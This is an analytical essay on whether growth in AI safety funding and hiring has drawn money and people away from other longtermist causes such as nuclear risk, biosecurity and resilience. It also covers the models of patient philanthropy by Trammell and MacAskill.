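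FJehn had applied for funding for other kinds of work and knew several people who had done the same, so the absence of grants wasn't due to a complete lack of applicants. Those applications might still have been weaker than the ones in AI. The manager offered to check whether the mix of applications differed from the mix of grants. Without that comparison, outsiders can't tell whether the fund rejected good nuclear projects or rarely received any.

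The fund closed for reasons other than a wish to give more to AI. EA Funds' *Closing the LTFF, Spending Down Funds, and a New AI Fund* explains that its managers had other work they thought more valuable. Some of the grants they were most excited about had also created legal difficulties for the fund's parent organisation, the Centre for Effective Altruism. And the fund was less necessary than in 2017, because many other funders now make small AI safety grants.

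The closure moved some money from a broad fund to a narrow one. Of the remaining balance, about $2.8 million is for existing applicants and longtermist projects, and about $0.9 million went to start the Transformative AI Fund. Donors had given that $0.9 million to a fund that could support any longtermist cause, and it will now go mainly to AI. But EA Funds says the old fund had become mostly focused on AI in practice, so most of the money would probably have gone to AI anyway. The amount diverted from other causes is likely far less than $0.9 million.

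#### The Emerging Challenges Fund

Longview Philanthropy's *Emerging Challenges Fund* (2026) gives a similarly practical reason for closing that fund. A public fund that covers several causes takes sustained time and attention, and Longview thinks it is better at advising major donors. Since 2022 the fund had granted more than $3.5 million for work on AI, engineered pathogens and nuclear weapons. Donors had not lost interest, as 2,171 of them contributed $1.5 million in 2025, according to Longview's *Join 2000 people donating through the ECF*.

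The fund's grants don't show AI displacing nuclear work either. Giving What We Can's *Longtermism Fund* (2022), written before the fund was renamed, describes a first round of $175,000. The Center for Human-Compatible AI received $70,000, the biosecurity group SecureBio $60,000, and a general longtermist research team $30,000. The remaining $15,000 paid for nuclear weapons policy work at the Council on Strategic Risks.

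The grants that Longview Philanthropy lists for 2024 were much larger, totaling about $1.3 million. More than half went to six European groups working on the EU's AI law. The Council on Strategic Risks received $210,000 to promote ways of deterring attack without nuclear weapons. Nuclear work therefore received more money, and its share of the fund rose from 9% to 16%.

Biosecurity's share fell from about a third of the first round to less than an eighth of the total in 2024. The only 2024 grant described as covering it was $150,000 to the Centre for Long-Term Resilience, for advice on both biosecurity and AI. Biosecurity may still have received more dollars than before, depending on how the Centre divided its work. These percentages are weak evidence of a trend because, with so few grants, a single decision can change them a great deal.

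#### What small donors can still fund

Nuclear work may be the first cause to regain a fund that Giving What We Can recommends. Giving What We Can approached eight organisations about an evaluation in 2026, and only Longview's Nuclear Weapons Policy Fund was available and ready. Giving What We Can expects results by December and plans to evaluate the Transformative AI Fund in early 2027, once that fund has a track record.

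In the meantime, some donations will have to wait. If the nuclear fund passes, it will probably receive part of the money that arrives from October 2026, and Giving What We Can will hold the rest until it finishes the 2027 evaluations. For small donors who rely on Giving What We Can's judgement, the closures have so far delayed donations more than they have shifted them to AI. Longview still has two nuclear specialists on staff, so the closure of its public fund doesn't mean it is leaving the field.

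### Other explanations for the losses

Some of the losses that people blame on AI safety have other causes. The collapse of the FTX Future Fund hurt pandemic prevention as well as AI safety. In its review of 2023, Coefficient Giving said that its available assets had also fallen by half, then recovered to about a quarter below their peak.

Using Jacco's original figures, a commenter calculated that between 2022 and 2024 longtermist grants fell 13%, global health grants 9%, and animal welfare grants 23%. Those figures left out several large funders, and with them included, total giving no longer appears to be in decline. Still, the fall in all three causes suggests that money was short for many causes in those years, for reasons that had little to do with AI.

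Nuclear work also lost one of its largest private backers, the MacArthur Foundation, which announced in 2021 that it would stop funding the field. That was before AI safety's recent growth, and MacArthur was never part of the longtermist group of donors. Nuclear organisations could therefore have become much poorer even if AI safety had received no money.

The cause of the shortage matters for deciding whether AI safety's growth did harm, but much less for a donor deciding where to give. If MacArthur's departure left good nuclear projects without money, an extra dollar for them became more valuable. A longtermist donor might then have good reason to fund nuclear work even if AI safety took no money from it.

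The money that AI companies give to AI safety can't explain the losses either, since little of it would have gone to another longtermist cause.

The remaining explanation is that donors chose AI because they judged it the better use of money. This counts fully as displacement, because the money would otherwise have gone elsewhere. But if the donors were right, v(AI) is higher than v(other), and the test gives a net benefit even when d is 1. To show harm, a critic would then have to show that the donors judged wrongly. The donors can't prove they were right by pointing to their own grants, since a large budget for AI safety shows only what they believed.

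### Does AI make other causes pointless?

Some people defend the move towards AI by arguing that if transformative AI may arrive within a few years, work on other problems is almost useless. This is a much stronger claim than saying that AI is more important. A donor can think that AI safety does ten times as much good per dollar and still believe that a dollar for pandemic prevention does plenty of good. The stronger claim is that v(other) itself falls nearly to zero, and people give three different arguments for it.

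#### "AI will solve the other problems"

The optimistic route assumes that people will build very capable AI that does what they intend. Such systems would design vaccines, detect asteroids and perhaps help to prevent wars far better than people can today, so donors should concentrate on making sure AI does what people intend.

This is a serious argument when applied to longtermist causes, because other protection is needed for less time if AI will soon remove the danger. Suppose the yearly chance of a pandemic that ends civilisation is small and constant, and that AI will eventually remove the danger. A project that halves the yearly risk does about ten times as much good if the danger lasts fifty years as if it lasts five.

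One reply is that many problems need more than intelligence. A vaccine has to be tested and manufactured, and a disarmament treaty needs governments willing to sign it. These steps could take years even after an AI system has found a technical answer. AI may also help attackers as well as defenders. If it makes engineered pathogens easier to produce, the yearly risk could rise steeply before the danger ends. In the example, a tenfold rise during the five years would restore all the value lost to the shorter period.

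Another reply is that the same argument would let donors neglect AI safety, because if future AI will solve pandemics, it might also solve the remaining safety problems. This reply seems less convincing. People have to make the first very capable systems trustworthy before they can safely rely on them for anything, so some AI safety work can't wait. The reply does count against AI projects that will only matter later.

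#### "If AI goes wrong, nothing else will matter"

The pessimistic argument is that if misaligned AI kills everyone, nuclear treaties and stockpiles of protective equipment will have achieved nothing lasting, so only preventing that outcome is worthwhile.

A full nuclear war would also make most other work pointless, yet few people conclude that everyone should work only on preventing one. The expected value of other work depends on how likely the catastrophe is. In *The Precipice*, Toby Ord put the chance of an existential catastrophe from AI over the next hundred years at about one in ten. If that is right, other work keeps about 90% of its expected value, because it still matters if AI does not destroy humanity's future. Even at a one-in-two chance, it keeps half. It would be almost worthless only if disaster were nearly certain, and in that case much AI safety work would probably fail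 too.

Ord put the existential risk from nuclear war at about one in a thousand, a hundred times lower than the risk from AI. That is a serious reason to put AI first, but diminishing returns could still make nuclear work the better use of the next dollar.

#### "Wait until the dust settles"

The third route is the argument that AI will change politics, technology and the economy so unpredictably that today's plans will soon be obsolete. On this view, donors to other causes should save their money and choose again afterwards.

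The same uncertainty affects AI safety. Future systems may work very differently from present ones, and new laws may make today's policy proposals obsolete. A donor who stops funding pandemic prevention because of this uncertainty should have similar doubts about much current AI work. Specialists who lose their salaries also find other careers, so if donors wait until the uncertainty is resolved, there may be nobody left who knows how to do the work.

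Past predictions of total upheaval are a reason for some caution. In 1951 Bertrand Russell wrote that, barring something quite unforeseeable, the century would bring the end of human life, a return to barbarism or a single world government. None happened, and ordinary diplomacy and arms control continued to matter. One failed forecast about nuclear weapons is weak evidence about AI, but it shows that a technology can be as dangerous as people feared without making everything else irrelevant.

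#### A smaller discount, and different causes

All three routes rely on the assumptions that nearly all the future's value depends on how the arrival of advanced AI goes, and that only direct work on AI can affect how it goes. Biosecurity is an obvious counterexample to the second. Systems that detect new pathogens early would help if someone used AI to design one, and the international contacts that health officials build could be useful in other AI emergencies.

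A more moderate claim, that short timelines may reduce the value of other causes by 50% to 90% rather than to nothing, is harder to dismiss. An 80% reduction would reverse many decisions. A cause that would otherwise do five times as much good per dollar as AI safety would do only the same amount, even before accounting for the importance of AI itself.

But no single reduction can apply to every cause. Lack of knowledge is now one of the main obstacles for someone who wants to make a biological weapon. If AI removes that obstacle, controls on the sale of dangerous materials become more valuable. AI doesn't make a supervolcano more likely to erupt, so a shorter period of danger lowers the value of preparing for one. Nuclear risk is somewhere in between, since AI might destabilise relations between nuclear powers or help them avoid mistakes.

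Recent grants roughly follow this pattern. Coefficient has greatly increased its biosecurity giving, and the Transformative AI Fund will consider nuclear projects that involve AI. As far as FJehn knew in 2025, the Long-Term Future Fund had funded nothing on asteroids or supervolcanoes for several years. Donors may have thought carefully about how AI changes each risk, but the same pattern would appear if they simply hired people who know about AI and funded what those people understood.

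The first explanation doesn't fit resilience well. ALLFED works on ways to feed people without normal harvests or trade, which would help after a nuclear war or a severe pandemic, and AI may make both more likely. If so, ALLFED's work should have become more valuable, but it had to cut back. Nobody has shown that ALLFED lost money to AI safety, but longtermist donors could have replaced that money with very little taken from AI safety.

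## Has AI safety drawn people away from other longtermist causes?

Coefficient Giving could raise its budgets for AI safety and biosecurity in the same year, but a biologist can't work full-time on both. AI safety organizations have almost certainly hired some people who would otherwise have worked on pandemics or nuclear war, though nobody knows how many. Most recruits seem to come from computer science, where few would have chosen another longtermist cause. Other causes' losses are probably heaviest among managers, policy specialists and others whose skills are useful in any cause.

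### Why people are harder to replace than money

A donor can invest money this year and spend it later, but a researcher can't recover a year spent on the wrong problem. People can train for later work, but training takes years and prepares them for some jobs much better than others. An arms control expert, for example, would need years of retraining to design vaccines, even if a grant were available.

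How much a cause loses when someone leaves depends on who can replace them. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a biosecurity group's first-choice candidate would do 10 units of good a year and its second choice would do 7. If the first choice goes to AI safety instead, biosecurity loses 3 units a year. But if three people study how to grow food after a nuclear war, and the one who understands the crops leaves and nobody else has that knowledge, the project may end. The cause would then lose the work of the other two as well.

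The test for net harm is the same for a person as for a grant, but the loss can be much larger or smaller than the person's salary.

### How many people work on AI safety

The most detailed recent count comes from a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, whose author searched for AI safety organisations and estimated the staff of 115 of them. By this count, the field had the equivalent of about 1,100 full-time workers in 2025, up from about 400 in 2022. Around 600 did technical work, and the rest worked in areas such as policy and advocacy.

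Readers found that the count was too low in some places and too high in others. Someone at the Center for Human-Compatible AI said it had about 18 technical safety staff, while the count listed 10. The same reader pointed out that many people work on safety without belonging to a safety organisation. But the count also included 25 people at a Cambridge research centre, when perhaps only a quarter of its work concerned transformative AI.

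The post's figures for AI companies are probably much too low. It listed 105 people at OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind combined. Olson (2026) made a rough estimate in her Bloomberg column, *Anthropic, OpenAI Talk Safety. Headcounts Don’t*. According to Mentat's summary of the column, *Safety's rounding error*, she counted roughly 373 full-time safety staff among more than 11,000 employees at those three companies and xAI. About 200 of the 373 were at OpenAI.

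Using Olson's figure for the companies would raise the field's total to nearly 1,400. This correction is rough because it mixes two years and two definitions of safety work. *Talent Constraints in AI Safety* (2026), a review of about three years of posts on hiring, found no reliable headcount for 2026.

Much of the field's growth has happened outside technical safety organisations. By one count, AI conferences accepted over 100 times as many safety papers in 2026 as in 2019. The organisations' staff grew by about 21% a year, or slightly less than fourfold over seven years. An automated classifier identified the papers, and researchers may now describe as safety research work that they once would not have. Still, papers increased so much more than staff that many of the new authors must be AI researchers who changed topic, and few of them would otherwise have worked on pandemics.

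Even a small share of the growth could be a serious loss for a small cause. Suppose one in twenty of the 700 workers AI safety added between 2022 and 2025, or 35 people, would otherwise have worked on nuclear risk. AI safety would have grown almost as much without them. But if longtermist work on nuclear risk would otherwise have employed 100 people, it would have lost more than a third of its workforce.

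### Careers advice after 2025

The careers charity 80,000 Hours has ranked AI as the most pressing problem since 2016, but for years it also researched careers in many other causes. In *We’re shifting our strategic approach to focus more on AGI* (2025), it announced that it would concentrate on helping people make the arrival of AGI go well, and would do little or no research on careers unrelated to AI. It acknowledged that this would leave those areas more neglected, and suggested that someone else might start a careers service for biosecurity or nuclear security.

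80,000 Hours received 9,444 applications for careers advice in 2024 and held 1,317 calls, about one for every seven applications (80,000 Hours, 2025). Its job board listed about 5,500 vacancies that year, and it knows of 142 people who found a position through the board. A later survey of 91 organisations found about 181 more placements (80,000 Hours, *Half-year update*). None of these figures shows how many people chose AI over another longtermist cause.

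The 2025 change probably affected advice less than the announcement suggests. According to 80,000 Hours, its advisers were already giving priority to people interested in AI. The head of advising later said the team would still talk to people considering any of the charity's top problems, but would be more selective with applicants who weren't mainly interested in AI. The job board still lists roles outside AI, because finding them takes little time away from finding AI roles.

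New articles, however, compete for writers' time, since a month spent on nuclear policy can't be spent on AI. One critic summarized the plans as devoting roughly 80% of new content to AI. The charity still covers dangers that AI makes worse, which partly protects biosecurity but not nuclear careers unrelated to AI.

The effect on newcomers may be larger and slower. In a 2024 survey of people in effective altruism, 59% said 80,000 Hours was important for getting them involved, the highest share for any answer. If a student's introduction to longtermism is mostly about AI, the student may never consider nuclear work, and a count of people changing jobs would not include that loss.

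The charity's reasons also depend on when AGI arrives. Until January 2026, the announcement referred to AGI by 2030. 80,000 Hours then changed this to "within the next decade", and now thinks AGI is more likely to arrive between 2030 and 2035 than by 2030. That would leave more time for specialist training to become useful. A student who decided against nuclear policy in 2025 because it would take too long to learn might have become useful there before AGI arrived.

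### Fellowships, grants and pay

Research fellowships now train more people than the field can easily employ. According to *Talent Constraints in AI Safety*, 2,000 to 2,500 people should complete them in 2026, around twice the number who worked in the whole field in 2025. Many fellowships accept fewer than 3% of applicants.

People who enter AI safety often stay in the field. MATS, which pairs new researchers with experienced mentors, reports that 80% of those who took part before 2025 went on to work on AI safety. MATS is prestigious, so the figure for other programmes may well be lower.

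AI safety is mainly short of people who can supervise. In late 2025 MATS Research interviewed 23 hiring managers, research leads and funders, mostly about technical work. They said there were plenty of talented junior researchers but too few senior ones to mentor them, so organisations hired only people who could work with little help. Many also expected AI to reduce the demand for junior technical staff within two to five years.

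A junior researcher who could work in either AI safety or biosecurity may therefore add little to AI safety. If a biosecurity group has a senior scientist with time to train that person, choosing AI safety is probably a loss, even if it is by far the more important cause. But biosecurity may have the same shortage of mentors, in which case the researcher would be hard to place in either field.

Competition for fellowship places also takes up applicants' time without benefiting any cause. Together, the fellowships receive more applications each year than there are people working in AI safety. One applicant, who had already completed a selective pre-university programme, spent six months applying to fellowships without success.

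BlueDot, which runs courses on AI safety, also pays people to change careers. Its *Career Transition Grants* page lists 84 grants worth $5.3 million, an average of about $63,000, as of November 2026. Recipients must work full-time on their transition, so the grants can take people out of other jobs. But the grants also support moves into biosecurity, and the page doesn't show how many went to each field, so some of the 84 recipients may have left an ordinary career for a longtermist cause other than AI.

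Smaller grants have grown even faster. An early BlueDot announcement described 77 "rapid grants" worth just over $50,000 in total, most of them for computing costs. By November 2026, BlueDot's *Grants* gave a total of 1,359 grants worth $4.3 million. The average is about $3,200, enough to run an experiment or an event but rarely enough to make someone leave a job.

AI companies attract people with much higher pay, often partly in shares, though some charities pay well too. 80,000 Hours advertised positions at $90,000 to $253,000 a year in 2026. A machine-learning engineer might still choose a company over a safety nonprofit for the money, but that only moves a worker within AI safety.

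Company pay is more likely to draw security specialists away from other causes. Nearly half the AI company jobs on the 80,000 Hours board required information security skills, according to an analysis cited in *Talent Constraints in AI Safety*. Laboratories that handle dangerous pathogens also need those skills but can't offer shares in an AI company as part of their pay.

### What members of the movement report

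The claim that other causes have stagnated rests mainly on testimony. In one online exchange, a member of the effective altruism movement said that whole areas of longtermism were "plodding along" because their best people kept going into alignment. The writer thought some of those areas might be critical for making AI go well. Given how important alignment is, they weren't sure the balance was wrong, but they thought technical biosecurity and perhaps forecasting might be exceptions.

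The other person in the exchange had the opposite impression. They thought many of the movement's clearest thinkers had chosen grantmaking, philosophy or general longtermist research, which left too few of them working full-time on AI and made the alignment field's reasoning worse.

Both could be right. Alignment may attract the most technically gifted people and still lack people with good judgement about which research matters. But neither gave a number or named an organisation that had lost staff. Their impressions probably depend on whom they knew and which people they counted as the best.

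Biosecurity and nuclear organisations could provide better evidence by reporting where departing staff went and how many of their preferred candidates turned them down for a job in AI. No such survey seems to have been published. Even within AI safety, *Talent Constraints in AI Safety* found almost nothing public and recent about what governance organisations need.

Departures alone would not show that AI safety had drawn people away either. A researcher who lost a job in ALLFED's cuts and then joined an AI group, for example, would have left because of the cuts.

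### Which people are scarce

Training for AI safety strongly favours researchers. In August 2025, a writer who had spent about 30 hours on the question found more than twenty full-time fellowships. Only three were for people who didn't want to do research, and none of those three accepted more than 2% of applicants.

The same writer cited a survey that asked 25 leaders in effective altruism what skills their movement most needed. Leadership, policy expertise and media engagement ranked highest. The survey covered the whole movement, so it is only indirect evidence about AI safety. But the MATS interviews and the 2026 review also point to a shortage of people outside junior research, including research managers, senior operations staff and people who understand both policy and the technology.

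The writer argued that research fellowships have become a general test of commitment, even for jobs that involve no research. Someone with a business degree and years of management experience may lose a management job to a former research fellow, because employers trust the fellow's motives more.

An experienced hiring manager disagreed and, if forced to choose, would hire the researcher, because a technical person can learn to manage people but a manager without technical knowledge would struggle to set priorities for a research team. Another commenter had taught mathematics to non-technical staff at an effective altruism organisation, and all of them dropped out. This is a good reason to prefer researchers for running technical teams, but a much weaker one for jobs in finance, communications or government relations.

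Some newer programmes train people for field-building, which includes running courses and helping candidates find jobs. For now, though, the shortages make competition with other causes more likely. A new interpretability researcher, who studies what happens inside AI systems, probably had no plans to work on pandemics, but a good policy adviser or head of operations could quickly move to a biosecurity group.

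Field-building shows how this can happen. *Talent Constraints in AI Safety* describes organisers of effective altruism groups as the closest thing to an outside supply of candidates, and its author came from that background. Those organisers used to introduce people to several causes. When one moves to AI safety, biosecurity may lose some future recruits without losing any current staff.

One commenter objected that environmental, religious and labour movements employ tens of thousands of experienced organisers. If AI safety groups recruited from these movements, they would take far fewer people from other longtermist causes. The groups would have to teach new staff about AI, but that may be cheaper than repeatedly hiring from the same small community.

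### The dispute over the movement's attention

The topics effective altruists discuss affect which careers newcomers consider. After 80,000 Hours announced its change, a widely discussed essay on the Effective Altruism Forum argued that the movement was losing its purpose by treating AI safety as all that mattered. Its author described a retreat where nearly everything was about technical AI safety or AI policy, with only "lip service to biosecurity".

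The essay's deeper worry is that people will forget why they chose AI. An organisation might tone down its concern about human extinction to gain influence, hire people who never shared that concern, and eventually lose it. The essay argues that the movement needs to keep comparing causes and asking what it values, partly so that its AI work stays useful. The author didn't think the movement had reached a crisis, and accepted that some groups were right to drop the effective altruism label.

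Arden Koehler, who works at the careers charity, replied that people and organisations have always had to aim at intermediate outcomes in order to do good. A malaria charity, for example, can try to reduce infections without reconsidering whether malaria is the best cause. This is persuasive for a single organisation, but less reassuring when the organisation that specialises in AI was also the main source of advice on choosing between causes.

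The evidence that attention has shifted too far is weak. The essay partly fictionalises the retreat, and one retreat would prove little anyway. In a separate discussion, someone who had met global health workers at effective altruism conferences reported that some no longer felt the movement was for them. That person suggested checking whether such people were attending fewer conferences or were less likely to return, which would be much better evidence than either anecdote.

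Another participant expected the problem to ease as AI safety built its own institutions. Someone who cares about global health can already work on it without joining effective altruism, and the same may become true of AI safety. Effective altruism could then go back to helping new people compare causes. But if its experienced organisers have left for AI safety by then, somebody will have to rebuild that work.

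MacAskill has proposed a different role for the movement. He thinks it should take on the transition to advanced AI, including the important questions that few people study. He works on the rights of AI systems, the values they should have, the governance of space, and what a good society would look like after AGI. In an interview with 80,000 Hours, he said that companies were trying to build AGI with no vision of how people and trillions of AI beings would live together, and that he had no clue what that society would look like either.

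This proposal partly answers the essay, since people who study such questions have to keep asking what a good future is. It also gives philosophers and lawyers work on AI besides alignment research. But it would not bring attention back to pandemics or nuclear war, and it could increase the competition for staff. Space governance, for example, needs people who understand agreements between rival powers, and some of the best candidates probably work on nuclear arms control.

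## When should a longtermist donor invest instead of giving now?

In the standard economic model, a patient donor with no particular date in mind gives away a small share of their capital each year, often between 1% and 3%, and invests the rest. This assumes that the money will keep its value and still be used as the donor intended, and that the next few decades aren't much more important than later ones. Many longtermists who work on AI reject that last assumption.

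### The model and its formula

The economist Philip Trammell did much of the formal work on patient philanthropy. *Discounting for patient philanthropists* (Trammell, 2020) sets out the donor's problem in a general form, where returns, costs and the discount rate can all change over time. *Dynamic public good provision under time preference heterogeneity* (Trammell, 2021) starts from a simpler version that holds them constant. A donor has a fixed sum, will give all of it to one cause, and chooses how much to spend at each moment over an infinite horizon.

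Three numbers determine the best plan:

- r is the yearly return on investments after inflation.
- δ (delta) is the discount rate, the yearly rate at which the donor counts later spending as worth less than present spending. A donor who cares equally about all generations has a low δ, but it should still cover the chance that later spending achieves nothing, for example because humanity has died out.
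- η (eta) measures how fast returns to spending diminish. If the donor doubles one year's spending, the marginal value of a dollar in that year falls to a half when η is 1, and to a quarter when η is 2.

The best share of the fund to give away each year is then

r − (r − δ)/η.

A dollar kept for a year grows by r, but the donor discounts what it buys by δ, so waiting gains about r − δ. If that gain is positive and the donor plans to spend the same amount in both years, moving a dollar from this year to next year does more good. But each dollar moved increases next year's budget, which lowers the marginal value of spending that year. The donor should stop moving money when next year's marginal value is enough below this year's to cancel the gain from waiting. Because a 1% rise in spending lowers marginal value by about η%, spending should grow by (r − δ)/η a year.

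A fund that earns r and gives away a constant share each year grows at r minus that share, and so does its yearly spending. Setting that growth rate equal to (r − δ)/η gives the formula.

With a return of 5% and a discount rate of 1%, the best spending rate is 5 − 4 = 1% a year when η is 1, and 5 − 2 = 3% when η is 2. A $100 million fund would give away $1 million in its first year if η is 1 and $3 million if η is 2. The smaller budget grows by 4% a year and the larger by 2%, so the smaller one catches up after about 55 years and is more than twice as large as the other in year 100.

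A higher return isn't always a reason to save more. When η is 1, the best spending rate equals δ, whatever investments earn. When η is 2, a rise in the return from 5% to 7% raises the best spending rate from 3% to 4%, because the fund will be so much richer later that an extra dollar will do less good then.

If returns diminish slowly, the formula stops working. In the example, it gives a rate of zero when η is 0.8 and a negative rate when η is lower. No plan is then best, because giving more slowly always does more good, but never giving does none. A donor who got this answer would need a more realistic model, probably one with an end date.

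The difference between 1% and 5% a year becomes very large over a long period. American law requires charitable foundations to pay out at least 5% of their assets every year. For the donor in the example, Trammell's equations imply that a fixed 5% rate is as bad as losing about 91% of the fund if η is 1, or 44% if η is 2. Most of that loss falls in the distant future, so the figures matter only to someone who actually discounts by 1% a year and expects the fund to last.

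The simple model also assumes that the investment return is safe and constant, one donor supplies all the money, there is no deadline, and a given budget does the same amount of good in any year. If transformative AI is likely to arrive around a particular date, the last two assumptions don't hold, and the best spending rate can be much higher.

### When other donors are less patient

AI safety has several donors, who may disagree about how fast to spend. Trammell's main result is that even slight disagreement can change what a patient donor should do.

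Suppose, with invented numbers, that two donors fund the same cause, investments return 5%, and η is 1. If each were the only funder, the patient donor would spend 1% of their money a year and the impatient donor 5%. If the patient donor starts with a tenth of the combined money, their best response in Trammell's main case is to give nothing for about 61 years. The impatient donor funds everything until their money runs out at that point, and the patient donor funds everything afterwards. Even a patient donor who starts with half the money would wait about 24 years.

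This happens because a dollar does the same good whoever gives it. The impatient donor already spends more in the early years than the patient donor thinks wise, and the patient donor can correct this only by holding back. The impatient donor can then spend even faster, knowing the patient donor will cover the later years. Total spending falls by more than half on the day the patient donor takes over, which neither would choose if they could plan together. Trammell proves they can do better by agreeing on a smoother schedule, and that the agreement can hold without a contract if each can see what the other spends and stop cooperating in response.

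Real donors differ this much. Trammell cites a survey of effective altruism donors in which 44% of 377 respondents gave future benefits the same weight as present ones, while 10% discounted them by 5% a year or more.

For a small AI safety donor, the choice depends mainly on how fast Coefficient Giving, which supplies most of the field's money, is spending. A donor who thinks it is spending too fast has a reason to save everything, since withholding even a large share of a small budget would barely change this year's total, but this model gives no reason to save if the donor thinks Coefficient's pace is right or too slow. A compulsory minimum payout hurts small patient donors most. Trammell finds that as such a donor's share of total funding shrinks towards zero, the rule becomes almost as bad for them as confiscation.

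### What a donor gains by waiting

Compound growth is the most obvious gain from investing. MacAskill adds that a fund can grow relative to the world economy as well as in dollars. If its return is one percentage point higher than the economy's growth rate, its share of the economy will be about seven times as large after 200 years. That share matters more than the dollar amount if the cost of influencing the world rises with the world's wealth. For example, a lobbying budget that seems large today would probably be negligible to a government in 2226.

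Donors who wait may also learn more about where to give. In MacAskill's example, a donor has a 60% chance of choosing the right project, which would do 1 unit of good, and a successor with better evidence would have an 80% chance. On average, the successor would do a third more good with the same money, even before any investment growth. Better projects may also appear later. Suppose today's best option does 1 unit of good, and a successor has a 50% chance of finding one that does 2 units and otherwise finds one that does only 0.5. The successor would do 1.25 units of good on average, so waiting is better. If the chance of finding the better option is only 10%, the average falls to 0.65, and the donor should give now.

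But if every donor waited for better research on AI risk, none of them would be funding that research. The prospect of knowing more later is therefore a much stronger reason to wait if a donor's money would go to direct work than if it could fund the research itself.

### What a donor can lose by waiting

Value drift is the gradual loss of a donor's original purpose. The donor may lose interest in the long-run future, or the people who later control the fund may prefer their own causes. Legal restrictions help, but they can commit money to a purpose that no longer makes sense. In an interview by Wiblin, Lempel and Harris (2020), *How becoming a 'patient philanthropist' could allow you to do far more*, Trammell accepted that changing values and financial losses are real dangers but argued that the gains from waiting are larger.

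Investments can fail, as the FTX Future Fund's grantees learned, and governments are more likely to try to seize or tax a fund as it grows. Trammell cites a 1961 newspaper report on the US government's fight against trusts designed to earn interest for 500 years, which some people feared would end up owning everything. In 2021 two American senators proposed payout rules for donor-advised funds, accounts where donors set money aside to give to charity later. Those accounts held almost $150 billion by a 2020 count. The proposed rules were far milder than seizure, but they would have forced patient donors to give sooner.

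As an approximation, a donor can add any constant yearly chance of losing the money, or its purpose, to δ. If value drift and seizure each have a 1% chance a year, δ rises from 1% to 3% in the earlier example. The best spending rate then rises from 1% to 3% when η is 1, and from 3% to 4% when η is 2.

These risks weaken the case for very long waits but don't eliminate it. With a 2% yearly chance of failure, fewer than one fund in fifty would last 200 years. But at a 5% yearly return, a surviving fund would grow to about 17,000 times its original size, so the average across all funds, including those that fail, is still about 300 times the original sum. Few donors should find that average reassuring, because almost all of it comes from the rare fund that survives, and diminishing returns make money concentrated in a few funds less useful than the same sum spread across many.

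Good opportunities can disappear while a donor waits. A government writes its first law on a new technology only once, and a research team that can't pay its staff this year may not exist in five years. The donor also loses any benefits that would have grown out of early work, such as a training course whose graduates might teach the next one. If such benefits grow by more than 5% a year, giving now is a better investment than shares that return 5%.

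### Is the present unusually influential?

Investing to give later is much less attractive if a dollar does far more good now than it ever will again. MacAskill argued in 2020 that this is probably not so. He tests the bold claim that people alive today are among the very most influential who will ever live, in a future that contains an astronomical number of people.

#### MacAskill's two arguments

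MacAskill's first argument is that, before considering any evidence, people should regard themselves as a random draw from everyone who will ever live. If a hundred trillion people are still to come, the chance of being among the million most influential is one in a hundred million. If humanity settles even a small part of the galaxy, the chance falls to about one in a million trillion. To raise the first figure to one in ten, the evidence would have to favour the claim that we are among that million by a factor of about ten million. A medical trial that only just reaches the usual standard of significance provides a factor of about three. MacAskill saw no reason to give informal arguments about AI and other dangers much more weight than that.

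He also finds the claim suspicious. If someone shuffled a pack of cards and dealt it in perfect order, people would naturally conclude that the shuffle went wrong. An argument that one's own time is the most important in history should raise similar doubts. People notice nearby events much more easily than distant ones, and those who want more action on extinction have a motive to exaggerate. The Qin philosopher Li Si made a similar claim when he urged his ruler to conquer rival states because it was "the one moment in ten thousand ages".

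MacAskill's second argument is that knowledge and moral understanding have improved over time, and if they continue to improve, later people will use money better than people can now. A well-educated European in 1600, who knew of almost no threats to human survival, believed in witches, and approved of slavery and torture, would have done better to pass money on to people alive today. The same may be true of someone in 1970, who had never heard of nuclear winter and could do little about engineered viruses or misaligned AI.

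MacAskill accepts that some features of the present count against his view. Civilisation is still small and lives on one planet, so a given sum is an unusually large share of its total resources. Growth is also unusually fast, and it can't last. After 10,000 years of 2% annual growth, the economy would have to produce 10¹⁹ times today's output for every atom in the galaxy. If new technologies determine humanity's future, a period that produces many of them is more likely to contain the decisive one. MacAskill considers this the best argument against his view, but he thinks it applies to the next few centuries as a whole as much as to today.

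#### The main replies

Mogensen (2022), in *The hinge of history hypothesis*, objects that MacAskill's version of the claim that this is a uniquely important time assumes a long future. People who make the claim often mean that humanity may soon die out. If they already knew that trillions of people would follow, preventing extinction would not be urgent.

The starting odds of being among the most influential people aren't tiny if there is a serious chance that few people will live after us, even if the expected number is large. Suppose there is a 10% chance that the present generation of 7.7 billion people is the last. A randomly chosen person alive today then has at least a one in 77,000 chance of being among the million most influential people from now on. That is more than ten trillion times MacAskill's lowest figure.

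Evidence would have to favour the claim by a factor of almost 9,000 to raise its probability from one in 77,000 to one in ten. But donors need to compare periods rather than individuals. If there is a 10% chance that this generation is the last, there is at least a 10% chance that it is the most influential one left, because no later generation would exist to receive the money. On those assumptions, the argument from starting odds doesn't establish that saving is clearly right.

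In the discussion of MacAskill's original post, Greg Lewis argued that the influence of people in a million years is irrelevant to a donor who can't send money that far. MacAskill largely accepts this and considers a weaker claim about the next thousand years, but he still finds it unlikely that the present would be the best time in that period to spend. Ord proposed different starting odds, under which earlier people are more likely to be influential. MacAskill replied that the results depend too much on which group of people one counts, and that the same method would have placed the most influential people in the distant past.

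The argument from history is also open to doubt. Mogensen points out that it makes the present more influential than every earlier period, and MacAskill's first argument treats that kind of claim as improbable. Earlier people also shaped the opportunities, knowledge and values of everyone after them. MacAskill can call them less influential only because he leaves out the good that people do through investment, which in his paper includes time spent persuading others to become altruists. Yet he suggests that shaping the values of an age, for example through religion, might count as direct work. Mogensen finds no clear principle for separating investment from direct work in this way. If investment meant any spending with a distant payoff, it would include almost everything that longtermists fund.

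MacAskill mentions that humanity could die out, or that some group could fix the world's values permanently, and that this makes earlier centuries more important. He sets the point aside because Trammell's model places it in δ instead of in the influence of a time. *Some initial thoughts on “Are We Living At The Hinge Of History”?* calls this weird, and calls it unfortunate that MacAskill gives no numbers for his starting odds or his final view. Setting this risk aside matters to a donor, because someone could agree with MacAskill that the present isn't especially influential and still believe there is a 3% chance every year that later spending will be useless. With η at 1, that belief alone justifies a spending rate of at least 3%.

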